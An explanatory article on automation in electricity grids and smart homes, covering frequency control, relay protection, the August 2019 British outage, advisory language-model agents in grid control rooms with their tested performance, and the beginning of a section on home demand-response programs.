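# Smart grids and smart-home controllers as autonomous agents: safety and oversight

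## How do power grids and homes run without a person deciding each step?

A smart grid is an electricity network that uses sensors, communication links and software to adjust generation, storage and consumption automatically. A smart home applies the same idea to a single building, where thermostats, chargers, batteries and appliances respond to temperatures, prices, schedules and spoken requests. Both rely on controllers, which are devices or programs that read measurements and adjust equipment in response. Controllers include a turbine governor made of spinning metal balls, a relay that opens a circuit breaker, and a program that charges a battery at night and sells the electricity in the evening. Agentic systems are a narrower group that pursue a goal over several steps, choosing and taking actions with little direction from a person.

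Engineers automated the grid long before anyone proposed using artificial intelligence in it, mostly because people react too slowly. Equipment has to clear a lightning fault in under a tenth of a second, and an engineer in a control room would need longer than that just to notice the alarm. Homes are automated more for convenience, since few people want to decide every half hour whether to heat the water.

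### Balance, frequency and voltage

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so at every moment generators and batteries have to supply what customers use plus what the lines lose. An imbalance changes the grid's frequency, the rate at which alternating current cycles, which is normally 60 times a second (60 hertz, or Hz) in North America and 50 in Europe. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021), a reference document from the body that oversees the reliability of North American grids, describes each interconnected grid as a single large machine in which all the generators turn in step. If a power station fails, customers go on drawing the same power, and the missing energy comes out of the spinning mass of the remaining generators, so they slow down and frequency falls. If supply exceeds demand, the generators speed up and frequency rises.

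Engineers call this stored energy of rotation inertia. Denholm, Mai and colleagues (2020) explain in *Inertia and the Power Grid*, a guide for the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), that it lasts only a few seconds, but this is enough time for valves and turbines to respond. Solar panels and batteries contribute no inertia because they connect through inverters, which are electronics with built-in rules for voltage and frequency. However, inverters can detect a falling frequency and react many times faster than a steam valve, so a grid with more inverters needs less inertia, even though it also has less.

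In steady conditions, frequency is the same everywhere on an interconnected grid, so a kitchen appliance can gauge the balance of supply and demand across the whole grid from its own socket, with no communication link. Frequency can fall only about 1% below the normal 60 Hz before relays start disconnecting customers, at 59.5 Hz in most of the United States and 59.3 Hz in Texas.

Voltage, the electrical pressure that pushes current through equipment, varies across the grid. It drops at the far end of a long, busy line and rises on a street where many roofs export solar power at noon. A fault lowers it most nearby. When lightning struck a 400,000-volt line north of London on 9 August 2019, voltage on the affected conductor roughly halved for an instant, and the dip was deepest close to the strike, according to the *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019) by ESO, which ran Britain's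 grid at the time.

### Who acts

A system operator keeps a grid's supply and demand in balance and its equipment within limits. Britain has a single system operator, ESO. In North America, organizations that NERC calls balancing authorities do the balancing. Texas and Quebec each have one, while the large eastern and western grids divide the work among many. Distribution companies run the local networks that reach homes. In Britain they also arrange for the relays that disconnect customers in an emergency, and they may not reconnect those customers until the system operator tells them to.

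Aggregators are companies that control many small devices and offer their combined effect to the grid or the market. A virtual power plant is a fleet of devices that acts like one power station. Demand response is a change in consumption when the grid operator requests it or in response to a price signal. Device makers write the software, choose the default settings and often run the internet service that connects the owner's phone to the device. The household buys the equipment, picks a comfortable temperature and pays the bill.

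Several parties can therefore share authority over a single device. With a rooftop solar inverter in the US, for example, the manufacturer builds in the capabilities, the distribution company chooses which of them to use and may adjust the settings within permitted ranges, and the household owns the inverter, usually without ever having seen the settings.

### Grid automation from milliseconds to hours

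Protection relays are the fastest layer of grid automation. A relay measures current and voltage at one end of a line and opens a circuit breaker when the readings match a fault, typically within a tenth of a second. It uses only its own measurements and, in some schemes, a signal from the relay at the other end.

Inverters follow rules that are nearly as quick. Under the original 2003 US standard for distributed energy resources (small generators, batteries and controllable loads connected near customers), a unit had to stop feeding the network within 0.16 seconds if voltage fell below half its normal value, and within 2 seconds if it fell to between 50% and 88%. An inverter can also raise or lower the voltage nearby by supplying or absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating flow that swings back and forth without delivering net energy. According to NRECA's *Guide to the IEEE 1547-2018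 Standard and Its Impacts on Cooperatives* (2019), written for rural electricity cooperatives, the 2003 standard prohibited small generators from regulating voltage, a 2014 amendment allowed it by mutual agreement, and the 2018 revision requires every unit to be capable of it.

According to NREL's summary of the 2018 standard, inverters that can regulate voltage do not do so by default. They hold reactive power at zero unless the distribution company decides that they should regulate voltage. They then follow a curve that pairs each voltage with an amount of reactive power, usually adjusting over a few seconds. Disconnection rules, by contrast, apply from the start. If a storm cuts off a street while its solar panels are still producing, the inverters must detect the isolated section and shut down within 2 seconds by default, which reduces the chance that a repair crew touches a live wire.

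Automatic frequency response works over seconds. NERC compares a generator's governor to cruise control in a car. In the old mechanical form, heavy balls spin with the turbine shaft; when the shaft slows they move inward, and a lever opens the steam valve wider. A setting called droop, written $R$, fixes how strongly output reacts to a change in frequency:

$$\Delta P = -\frac{P_{\text{rated}}}{R} \times \frac{\Delta f}{f_0}$$

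Here $P_{\text{rated}}$ is the generator's full output and $f_0$ the normal frequency. With a common setting of 5%, a generator on a 60 Hz grid responds to a 0.1 Hz fall by raising its output by 3.3% of its rating, if it has that much spare capacity. The extra output shrinks towards zero as frequency returns to normal, so governors can stop a fall but cannot restore 60 Hz by themselves. ACER, the European Union's agency for energy regulators, describes the equivalent European reserves as the first line of automatic response, active within seconds.

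If frequency keeps falling, relays on the distribution network disconnect whole areas. British rules divide demand into blocks and disconnect more of them as frequency drops further. Once frequency crosses a threshold, the relays act within seconds at most, with no exceptions for customers on the distribution company's disconnection list, which on 9 August 2019 included Newcastle airport.

Automatic generation control then works over minutes to bring frequency back. A computer in the control room collects frequency, generator outputs and flows to neighbouring areas, typically every two to six seconds, and calculates the area control error (ACE), the number of megawatts (MW) by which its area is over- or under-producing. Leaving aside small corrections, NERC defines it as

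$$\text{ACE} = (N_{\text{actual}} - N_{\text{scheduled}}) - 10B\,(f_{\text{actual}} - f_{\text{scheduled}})$$

where $N$ is the net flow out of the area and $B$, a negative number in megawatts per 0.1 Hz, is the area's share of the duty to support frequency. NERC works through an example in which an area has bought 300 MW but is drawing 310, $B$ is −50 and frequency stands at 60.01 Hz. The flow term is −10 MW and the frequency term adds 5, so ACE is −5 MW. The area should generate 5 MW more even though frequency is already a little high, because it is taking more from its neighbours than the high frequency excuses. Software then signals generators to move up or down. In Europe, providers of automatically activated reserve must deliver it within 5 minutes and providers of manually activated reserve within 12.5 minutes, according to a European *FAQ from Stakeholder Workshops* on the platforms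 that share such reserves across borders.

Market dispatch is slower still, running every few minutes to an hour. Market software selects which generators, batteries and flexible loads should run, generally the cheapest combination that stays within the network's limits. People in the control room forecast demand, plan for equipment outages, hold reserves and step in when the automatic layers are not enough.

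Most of these layers came into play within five minutes on 9 August 2019. ESO's log gives the sequence:

| Time after the lightning strike | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0.07 seconds | Protection relays opened both ends of the line |
| About 1 second | Automatic frequency response began |
| 20 seconds | Automatic equipment switched the line back in |
| 25 seconds | Frequency stopped falling, at 49.1 Hz |
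| From about 27 seconds | ESO called on 400 MW of short-term reserve |
| 58 seconds | A gas turbine tripped, with all automatic response already in use |
| 76 seconds | Frequency reached 48.8 Hz and relays disconnected 931 MW of demand |
| 107 seconds | The control room began instructing further generators |
| 4 minutes 42 seconds | Frequency returned to 50 Hz |
| About 44 minutes | Distribution companies had reconnected all 1.1 million customers |

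Control-room staff contributed a great deal to the recovery, with actions that ESO counts at 1,240 MW. But they had very little influence over the first half minute, and none over which customers lost power. People had already decided those matters when they wrote the security standard and chose the relay settings. The standard required enough automatic response to cover the loss of 1,000 MW, the largest single source at that hour, but the grid lost 1,481 MW of generation within about a second.

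### The same arrangement at home

A basic thermostat acts over minutes, turning the heating on when the room is slightly below a set temperature and off when it is slightly above. The gap keeps the boiler from switching on and off too often. A learning thermostat also follows a schedule inferred from occupants' adjustments and motion sensors, and it may accept signals from an aggregator to pre-heat the house or let it cool for an hour.

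A car charger signals how much current the car may draw, and the car's electronics take as much of that as the battery can accept. Safety circuits cut the power in a fraction of a second if current leaks to earth. An app may also choose the charging hours based on electricity prices and when the owner wants to leave. Home batteries work the same way. Protective electronics stop the battery at unsafe temperatures or voltages, the inverter follows the grid rules described above, and a separate program, often on a remote server, decides every few minutes whether to charge, discharge or wait.

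A hub links devices from different makers and runs routines that its owner sets up, such as turning on the hall light when the front door opens after sunset. A voice assistant turns speech into text and the text into a command. Older assistants matched requests against a list of known commands. Newer ones may use a large language model to work out what the speaker meant and which devices to operate, and they can create routines that keep running after the conversation ends.

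Each of these devices needs a fallback, a safe way to behave when it loses contact or its controller fails. A thermostat that loses its internet connection should keep to its stored schedule. A voice assistant that depends on a remote server may stop working, which matters little if the wall switches still work.

Shifting household demand is one of the better-supported uses of AI in electricity. Van Soest, Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues (2024), in *The use of AI for improving energy security*, scanned the literature and ran a power-system model for the research organisation RAND. They found that AI applications on the customer's side of the meter, such as load shifting, strengthened energy security. They found no evidence that applications on the utility's side were effective, though they acknowledge that their method may explain this.

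### Rules, optimisers, learned policies and language models

Controllers differ in speed and in how they choose an action. The second difference matters more to anyone who has to check them.

A fixed-rule controller turns a measurement into an action using a formula or threshold that an engineer chose in advance. Relays, governors and simple thermostats work this way. An engineer can write out what one of these devices will do for every reading, but predicting what ten thousand of them will do together is harder.

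An optimiser has an objective and a set of limits, and it computes the actions. For a home battery, the objective might be to minimise

$$\sum_t p_t\,(c_t - d_t)$$

where $p_t$ is the price in each period, $c_t$ the energy bought to charge and $d_t$ the energy discharged and sold. The limits keep the stored energy between empty and full, and account for losses. Nobody writes the schedule. If a tenth of the energy disappears on the way in and out, electricity bought at 10 cents is worth selling at anything above 11.1 cents, wear on the battery aside, and the program finds the hours that pay best. The result is only as good as the objective. A program that minimises the bill will happily drain the battery an hour before a power cut unless somebody added a limit that keeps some energy back.

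Learned policies replace the engineer's formula with one fitted to data. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to increase that reward. The result is a policy $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$, which gives the probability of each action $a_t$ after a history $h_t$ of observations, actions and rewards. Trial and error on a live grid could cause blackouts, so developers train these controllers on simulated grids. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Smart Grids* (2026), a review of the field, found that most have run only in simulation or on test benches that connect real hardware to a simulated network. One safeguard it describes is a filter that replaces an unsafe action with a permitted one. Learning thermostats are a simpler household example, and their errors have much less serious consequences.

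In a language-model agent, a large language model chooses the steps and calls software tools to carry them out. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each according to probabilities that depend on the text so far. Nothing in that process makes the output obey circuit physics or cable limits. To address this, Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, propose dividing the work. The model interprets the request and picks the tools, a conventional solver does the arithmetic, and a separate check tests the result against physical limits before anyone receives it. They tried this on car-charging schedules, using charging records from Caltech. A language model working alone left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much energy undelivered as an agent that called an optimiser, and the agent matched the optimiser's own best schedule.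 Researchers are building similar agents for grid control rooms.

In practice, these kinds of controller are often combined. A spoken request to have the car ready by seven may pass from a language model to an optimiser, and then to a charger with fixed safety rules. This layering protects against unsafe instructions as long as the charger rejects any that break its rules.

### Four measures of autonomy

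*Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Smart Grids* ranks grid software on five levels of autonomy. Level 0 software only advises, and the review places most of today's machine learning in power systems at this level. At Level 1, software proposes specific actions for an operator to accept or reject. At Level 2, it acts within set bounds while operators keep an override. At Level 3, several agents coordinate while people mainly set policy. Level 4 covers long-term planning and market design, where software explores options and people approve them.

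The distinction between advice and action is useful. A single scale of autonomy levels is less useful, because a Level 4 planner cannot move a switch until somebody approves its plan, while a Level 2 voltage controller acts all day. It is clearer to ask separately how wide a range of actions the controller has, how long a task it pursues, how freely it can choose its means, and who can stop it.

| Controller | Range of actions | Length of task | Freedom in choosing means | Who can stop it |
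|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection relay | Opens one breaker | Under a tenth of a second | None; engineers fix the settings | Utility staff, but only beforehand |
| Learning thermostat | Heating and cooling in one home | Hours, repeated for months | Timing and temperature, within limits | The household at any time; the maker or an aggregator remotely |
| Battery-trading program | Charging, discharging and market bids, for one battery or thousands | A day or so ahead, with frequent revision | Any schedule its limits allow | The aggregator; the household by leaving the scheme or switching off |
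| Language-model assistant | Every device and service the owner has linked | Seconds, or indefinitely through routines | Wide; it composes its own steps | The household or the service provider, if they notice in time |

A relay barely counts as an agent, because it senses and acts but carries no plan from one moment to the next. The review defines an agentic system as one that keeps an internal record of goals and conditions, interacts directly with the grid, makes decisions over several steps, and adapts through feedback. A battery-trading program does the first three but may not adapt, since many optimisers revise their schedules all day without learning. A learning thermostat adapts but barely plans. A language-model assistant can plan, and can adapt through any notes or memory it keeps between conversations. Among other household devices, a plain charger or a hub running its owner's routines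 is closer to the relay, while a charger that plans around tomorrow's prices is closer to the battery program.

The four measures do not rise together, and none of them shows how much damage a controller can do. Relays with no freedom disconnected 931 MW in Britain. A language-model assistant with access to every lamp and lock in a house controls only a few kilowatts, though the same service running in a million houses would control far more.

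The "who can stop it" column is the hardest to fill in accurately, because someone who is asleep or watching forty other screens can make little use of a right to intervene. Stopping the assistant also may not stop what it has started. A heating routine it created in March stays in the hub and keeps running until somebody finds and deletes it.

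## What do AI agents do in grid control rooms, and how well?

In the electricity industry, the language-model agents examined here read maintenance requests, search procedures, set up simulations and write recommendations, and then an engineer or operator decides. None opens a breaker, changes a generator's output or disconnects a customer, so they have less direct control than a voice assistant that can turn on the heating in a house. Relays, governors and automatic generation control still handle fast control without any language model.

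The systems have reached very different stages.

| System | Stage in 2026 | What the agents work on |
|---|---|---|
| Genie, California ISO | In production, according to its vendor | Requests to take equipment out of service |
| Agentic Grid Planning, Duke Energy | In use for parts of the work | Studies for connecting power stations |
| ThinkLabs AI, Southern California Edison | First phase of a collaboration | Studies for connecting customers |
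| Amazon's tools at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory | Trial in the laboratory's own operations centre | Support for operators during storms, fires and attacks |
| pypowsybl-mcp, RTE (France) | Prototype | Simulation studies |
| GridMind, Argonne National Laboratory | Research prototype | Scheduling and failure analysis on test networks |
| eGridGPT, National Laboratory of the Rockies | Research project | Alarms and operator support |

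### Outage review at the California ISO

The California Independent System Operator (California ISO) runs the grid for about 80% of the state and part of Nevada, according to GovTech. It also runs RC West, a reliability coordinator that monitors the grid across much of the western United States and steps in when trouble in one area threatens another. Demand across that territory peaked at about 125,000 MW in August 2025, according to *RC West Summer 2026 Readiness Meeting* (2026), California ISO's slides for the companies RC West oversees.

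An "outage" in this work usually means that a line or power station is out of service, not that customers have lost power. The owner files a request to switch the equipment off for maintenance, and the ISO works out whether the grid can do without it that day. Staff also log equipment that has failed unexpectedly. The details feed into market software and reliability studies, so a wrong date or a missing component can cause problems in real time. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, an article written for the ISO during the project's pilot stage, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan compare the job to airport security, where staff check every entry because a single error can have serious consequences.

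RC West receives more than 500 new generation requests and 200 new transmission requests every day, and about 3,000 outages are active at any time. These figures come from *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, Khuhro's account of a 2026 conference panel where the ISO's Gopakumar Gopinathan presented the project. Khuhro is a senior vice president at Open Access Technology International (OATI), which built the software. Reviewing the requests takes around 40 hours of staff time a day across several teams, or about three and a half minutes per new request.

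Before the project, staff in separate departments read the requests, looked up similar past outages, copied numbers into the ISO's grid software and ran calculations. OATI held sessions with more than 200 of them to find out where the time went, as Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes. Its software, Genie, divides the work among several agents that share information through a coordinating program:

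| Agent | When it runs | What a reviewer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow agent | Every night | A report on the next day's outages, with flags on anything unusual |
| Advisor agent | When a reviewer asks a question | Answers about procedures and past outages, with citations |
| Recon agent | Continuously | Alerts about critical outages as grid conditions change |
| "Autonomous" agents | When an event or the coordinating program starts them | A mixture of the above |

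"Autonomous" describes only how the last group starts work. These agents analyse, monitor and advise like the others, and have no authority over equipment.

When a reviewer asks a question, the software first searches the ISO's procedures and past requests, then passes what it finds to the language model, which writes an answer with references. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation, and engineers use it because a model given the right document is less likely to invent an answer. The software also has to understand the ISO's vocabulary. Khuhro gives the example of a reviewer who asks which outages affect "COI". In this control room that means the California-Oregon Intertie, a group of lines that can carry up to 5,100 MW south into California, but a general chatbot may take it for a certificate of insurance. Genie therefore uses a dictionary of the ISO's own terms to read requests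 and their attached free-text notes. It also compares each request with earlier ones for the same equipment or location.

Khuhro reports that the nightly run covers more than 500 next-day outage requests in under eight minutes, before the reviewers arrive. It checks whether each outage has the right modelling and market data, compares it with past cases and scans for keywords. Finding a procedure or a wiring diagram now takes seconds instead of minutes. A new map also shows staff how much spare capacity each balancing authority has.

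Reviewers see the evidence behind each recommendation and have the final say. At the pilot stage, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan also promised that operators would keep the decision and that the AI's suggestions would "remain advisory". As a further check, an RC West engineer reviews the study of the coming day at seven each evening. Under a new rule, transmission companies must also get an RC West operator's verbal approval in the half hour before starting work on a planned outage that affects one of the most important limits.

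California ISO has been more cautious than its vendor in describing how far Genie has moved into production. In July 2025 staff were still testing four agents one at a time. OATI's Abhimanyu Thakur told Latitude Media that this was because AI systems can hallucinate and the company wanted to check the parts before building one large system. The aim was to have the tool in the outage software by December, but California ISO still called the work a pilot in its review of 2025. DISTRIBUTECH's *Here, at last* (2026), the notice for a February conference session that OATI sponsored, said the session would cover deployment in an operating environment, though it also described the platform as still in development. In May 2026 the ISO told grid companies that RC West was "testing" an AI tool that monitors next-day capacity. Khuhro, writing after a conference later that year, describes the whole platform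 as live.

These accounts can all be true, since a tool can go from testing to daily use in a few months. But neither the ISO's article nor its May slides include the eight-minute figure or any other measure of performance, so the numbers depend on the vendor's report of what the ISO presented.

The more serious gap is the lack of evidence about how useful the eight-minute run is. In July 2025, the ISO wanted first to measure whether Genie reduced total review time, and it was still working out a baseline. Khuhro now gives a baseline of 40 hours but doesn't say how long reviewers take with Genie's help. If they still examine every request as they did before, the run saves them very little time. If they mostly trust the report, its usefulness depends on how many faulty requests it lets through, which Khuhro doesn't give either. At 700 requests a day, a 1% error rate would mean seven misjudged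 requests every day.

An audience member at the conference asked how to test for events that a model misses. The panel recommended comparing results with classical methods, validating each use and each area separately, and keeping people as a second line of defence. That last safeguard depends on reviewers continuing to check closely the requests the software has passed, even after months of good reports.

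### Studies for new connections

Before a power station can join the grid, engineers simulate the network with the new plant attached to find out what would overload and which upgrades would fix it. According to T&D World, more than 2,000 GW of generation and storage in the United States was waiting for a transmission connection at the end of 2025, and projects that began operating that year had spent a median of more than five years in the process.

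Duke Energy, one of the largest American utilities, uses agents from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for part of this work. The agents prepare the data and run the studies with the simulation software, grid models and engineering standards that Duke's engineers already used. The software does the calculations, and the engineers direct each study and make the final decisions. AWS claims that preparing the data took about two weeks by hand and now takes hours.

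Two weeks is a small part of a five-year wait, and the claim covers only one stage of a study. The saving could still matter because, according to AWS, demand for these studies is growing faster than the supply of engineers who can do them. PJM, the system operator for much of the mid-Atlantic region, also uses AI to streamline parts of the process, according to Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster*.

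Southern California Edison has a similar backlog of requests for new or larger connections. An engineer spends about six hours on each project, but the customer waits 30 to 35 days for the analysis because requests pile up and engineers have other duties. ThinkLabs AI (2026), which works with the utility, announced that its software can process a year of hourly power flows for more than 100 circuits in under three minutes. Its agents then flag any overloads, recommend remedies such as a battery or flexible demand, and produce an engineering report in under 90 seconds. These are the vendor's figures, and they measure speed rather than accuracy.

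At Duke, AI agents operate a conventional simulator. ThinkLabs instead trains a model on tens of thousands of power-flow scenarios to do the power-flow analysis itself, which accounts for much of the model's speed.

### Prototypes in France and the United States

RTE, which runs France's high-voltage grid, has a related problem on a larger scale. Its latest ten-year plan combines 18 sets of assumptions about production and consumption, and experts have to prepare data, run simulations and interpret results for many variations. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026), written by two RTE employees, describes a tool that lets language models operate the company's own simulator.

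The software, pypowsybl-mcp, uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to other software and data. It gives an agent 34 tools in seven groups. Sixteen inspect or change a simulated network, and others calculate flows, test equipment failures or draw diagrams. None of the groups includes a tool for sending commands to real equipment.

Picault and Goubet ran into problems that small demonstrations avoid. Most MCP servers treat each request separately, but each step of a grid study builds on earlier ones, so RTE's server keeps each user's network model in memory throughout a session. Results can also be too long for a language model to read, so the server filters out limit violations that it classes as unimportant, though the agent can request the full details. This makes the filter part of the safety case, because an agent that sees a short, clean list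 has little reason to request the rest.

They also want access to depend on the user's job, so that operations staff could not use planners' tools for changing a network's structure. They require expert validation at critical points, partly because of the EU AI Act. The tool has completed failure studies on standard test networks and on models the size of RTE's real grid, but Picault and Goubet call these tests preliminary and list several problems to solve before anyone uses it in operations.

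Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* describes a research system that lets control-room operators ask questions in ordinary language. One agent works out how to schedule generation cheaply and safely. Another takes a weather forecast, simulates a hurricane and looks for equipment that could fail and ways an outage might spread. Language models coordinate the agents and explain the results, while established tools produce all the numbers.

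Two other American laboratories are trying out tools to support operators. The National Laboratory of the Rockies (formerly NREL) has an alarm-analysis tool that runs on local computers with no cloud connection, as Choi (2026) explains in *Control Room of the Future*. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) is working with AWS on systems that combine language models with explicit knowledge of physics. These systems could advise operators on, for example, where to shut off power during a wildfire or how to keep it flowing in a hurricane. According to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*, PNNL will test them in its operations centre.

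### One task, from request to approval

Picault and Goubet show their agent's plan for a typical task, which is to disconnect line 171 in a standard 118-node test network and summarise which limits the grid would then break. The same steps are easier to follow on an invented network with three nodes.

A town at node C uses 300 MW. A cheap generator at node A supplies 240 MW, and a more expensive one at node B supplies 60 MW. A line connects each pair of nodes. The A–C and B–C lines can each carry 320 MW, and the A–B line can carry 200 MW. All three have the same reactance, the property that mostly determines how power divides between alternating-current lines.

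An operator asks the agent whether tomorrow's schedule would still work if any one line failed. Engineers call this an N-1 test, since the grid has to work with one of its N components missing. In the French design, the agent first shows its plan to the operator, who can correct it before anything runs.

The language model turns the question into a tool call that instructs the simulator to load tomorrow's network, list the three lines as possible failures and run a security analysis. The model does not estimate any flows itself.

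**The power-flow calculation.** The simulator finds the flows that fit the physics of the whole network at once. In a common simplification that ignores losses and voltage changes, it solves

$$P_{ij} = \frac{\theta_i - \theta_j}{x_{ij}}, \qquad \sum_j P_{ij} = G_i - D_i$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the flow from node $i$ to node $j$, $x_{ij}$ is the line's reactance, and $G_i$ and $D_i$ are generation and demand at node $i$. The unknowns are the angles $\theta$, which describe how far the voltage wave at each node runs ahead of or behind the others. With equal reactances, two thirds of each generator's output takes the direct line to the town and one third goes the long way round. The simulator then removes each line in turn and solves the equations again.

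| Line | Limit | Normal flow | Flow if A–C trips | Flow if A–C trips, after moving 50 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–C | 320 MW | 180 MW | 0 | 0 |
| B–C | 320 MW | 120 MW | 300 MW | 300 MW |
| A–B | 200 MW | 60 MW | 240 MW | 190 MW |

If line A–C trips, all of A's output has to flow through B, which overloads line A–B by 40 MW. Losing either of the other lines causes no overload.

**The proposed action.** The agent reads the results and suggests producing 30 MW less at A and 30 MW more at B.

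A separate program checks the change by applying it to the simulated network and repeating all three failures. With A at 210 MW, the loss of A–C would still overload A–B by 10 MW, so the program rejects the proposal and returns the reason. The agent tries again with 50 MW, and every line stays within its limit in every case. Rojas and colleagues recommend a design in which the agent gets a limited number of attempts and, if they all fail, must report that instead of offering an unverified number. According to *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026), a check that relies on the same wrong data as the agent adds little assurance.

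The operator sees the overload, the proposed change and the simulator's results, then decides whether to approve the change. The operator may have reasons to reject it. If electricity from B costs $20 more per megawatt-hour, the safer schedule costs an extra $1,000 an hour. The operator might prefer to keep the cheaper schedule and arrange for A to cut its output quickly if A–C trips, or might know that the generator at B is due for a test tomorrow. If the operator approves the change, they enter the new schedule in the ordinary dispatch system, which the agent cannot access.

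PNNL's agents follow much the same steps, according to Khuhro. They look for overloads and voltage problems, identify routes for moving power, check what the generators can do, and then repeat the failure analysis with the recommended action in place. In Grid-Agent, another research system, a second agent tests the planning agent's proposals in an isolated simulation.

### Why conventional solvers do the calculation

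The example shows why a plausible guess is dangerous. A–B is the only line that overloads, even though it looks the safest in normal operation, when it carries only 60 MW of its 200 MW capacity. A language model would likely write that A–B has plenty of spare capacity, because that sounds plausible.

A second difficulty, according to Rojas and colleagues, is that a model's correct and incorrect numbers appear in the same format and with the same confidence, so an operator can tell them apart only by running the solver. If someone has to run the solver anyway, the model's number saves no work. A conventional solver also gives the same answer for the same inputs, and other engineers can repeat the calculation. One of RTE's 34 tools exports the study as a program for this purpose.

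Rojas and colleagues write their division of labour between model and tools as

$$z_i = \mathcal{T}_{k_i}(h_i), \qquad y = \mathcal{H}(x, c, z)$$

At each step $i$, the agent picks a tool $\mathcal{T}_{k_i}$ and gives it the current task state $h_i$, and the tool returns a result $z_i$. The language model $\mathcal{H}$ then writes the answer $y$ from the request $x$, any background material $c$ and the tools' results $z$.

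The solver makes $z_i$ a correct answer to the question it received, but the agent chooses that question and reports the result, and it can get either wrong. It may pick the wrong tool, load yesterday's network, leave a failure off the list or misdescribe a correct result. At the 2026 conference, Alex Anderson of PNNL reported that language models make errors of this kind. They invent categories of grid data, and sometimes write a database query in a different query language from the one the user asked for. PNNL describes all the equipment, connections and measurements in one standard vocabulary, the Common Information Model, so that an agent has fewer opportunities to guess. Anderson also warned that an agent with out-of-date measurements can give invalid answers however good its tools are.

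ThinkLabs, by contrast, uses a trained model to do work that a solver would otherwise do. There is a reasonable case for this in planning, where an engineer can screen thousands of circuits quickly and use a conventional solver for the few that come close to a limit. A mistake there wastes time or money long before it could affect a customer's supply. The case is much weaker in a control room, where operators most need the answer in unusual conditions that the training scenarios may not have covered. Choi lists this among the obstacles to AI in grid operation. Another is a shortage of training data, because confidentiality agreements cover most of it.

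### How well the agents do in tests

Few results have been published, and they are better for tasks in which the solver does most of the computation. The car-charging agent, for example, matched its optimiser's best schedule. GridDebugAgent, another prototype from Rojas and colleagues, had the harder task of diagnosing and repairing simulated networks that a component failure had pushed beyond their limits. It fully repaired 17 of 39 cases (44%) and reduced the total number of violations by 52.3%.

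An agent that fails to repair 22 of 39 cases is not ready to run a grid, though it could still help an engineer who would otherwise start from nothing. The sample is also small. If the 39 cases were randomly selected from a larger set, the true success rate could plausibly be between about 30% and 60%.

The gap between the two results probably arises because, in the charging task, the optimiser finds the best schedule once the agent has described the problem correctly, whereas in network repair the agent has to choose which of many possible changes to try. A trusted solver prevents false numbers, but it can only report whether a change worked, so the agent can keep proposing changes that fail until it runs out of attempts.

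GridMind's results are harder to interpret because Argonne National Laboratory gives no number of tasks or success rate. The lab ran GridMind on several standard network models with GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and another OpenAI model, all of which have newer successors, and reports that it "consistently produced correct results" with each of them. RTE reports that its agent can load a network, set up the failures and retrieve the results, but leaves measuring its performance for later. The published figures from California are about time.

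A fuller evaluation would need several separate measures. Rojas and colleagues propose four groups: whether the agent completes the task, whether its numbers match the solver's, whether it describes the results faithfully and fails safely, and how much time and money it uses. Safe failure is easy to neglect because an agent that admits failure scores no better on task completion than one that makes up an answer. RTE plans to test its tools without a language model first, then the agent's whole sequence of steps, and then how well its own staff work with the agent. This order helps show whether a wrong result came from the simulator, the agent or how someone read the report.

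Utilities do not yet have a common test for comparing products. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) surveyed agents for power systems, vehicles and robots, computing centres and communication networks. They found that all four fields had no standard way to evaluate trustworthiness, little monitoring of running agents, and inadequate human oversight. They also warn that errors can build up as an agent repeats its cycle of observing and acting, and that a small mistake by one agent can spread to others that use its output. A test that scores single answers would miss both problems, which matter for a system like Genie because several agents share information and feed the same reports.

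### What separates advice from action

An agent that advises needs little technical change to act. If it can send a network model to a solver, it could send a schedule to a dispatch system in much the same way, provided somebody built the connection and gave it permission. The operators described here have chosen not to do this. The French, Argonne and Californian systems are advisory because of the tools the agent has and the point at which a person decides, and the same language model could be used in a very different setup.

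Some plans would also have AI help operators take action. At the 2026 conference, Vikas Singhvi of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the American industry's research body, presented a "Control Room of the Future" in which AI supports all of an operator's work, from understanding the situation to making decisions and taking actions such as dispatching generators, switching equipment and restoring supply after an emergency. People would stay involved throughout and could still control everything manually. Singhvi also distinguished AI that automates reports and studies from AI that suggests what an operator should do, because companies that confuse the two tend to expect the wrong things. Most systems in use in 2026 are closer to the first kind.

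The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding AI that would help manage grid operations, speed up connection studies and support operators in real time, according to Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026).

Choi lists obstacles that are as much institutional as technical. Utilities avoid cloud services because of security standards for grid control systems, so they need models that run on their own computers. They recover hardware costs through regulator-approved prices, which slows large purchases of AI chips. Control room staff also defer to expertise, and operators of the North American transmission grid must hold a NERC certificate. Choi asks whether an AI system would need one too.

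## Whom does a home energy controller serve?

Home energy controllers act directly, while the language-model agents in grid control rooms only advise. Once a household has joined a demand-response program or a virtual power plant, a company can raise the household's thermostat setting, delay charging its car or sell the energy in its battery without needing approval for each change. The household is usually paid and can usually cancel a change it dislikes, but the company writes the terms for both.

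### How devices join

Owners can often enroll a thermostat in a program with a few taps. They accept the terms of an offer in the maker's app or an email, which gives an aggregator permission to adjust the device. Ontario households receive C$75 for joining and C$20 for each further year, according to *Peak Perks Program Reaches Milestone Enrollment* (2025), a notice from IESO, the province's system operator.

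Battery programs can involve more companies. In one that Vistra (2026) expanded in Texas, its retail brand, TXU Energy, pays the household, and Enphase makes the battery. Kraken's software switches homes to battery power when demand is high and exports any surplus to the grid.

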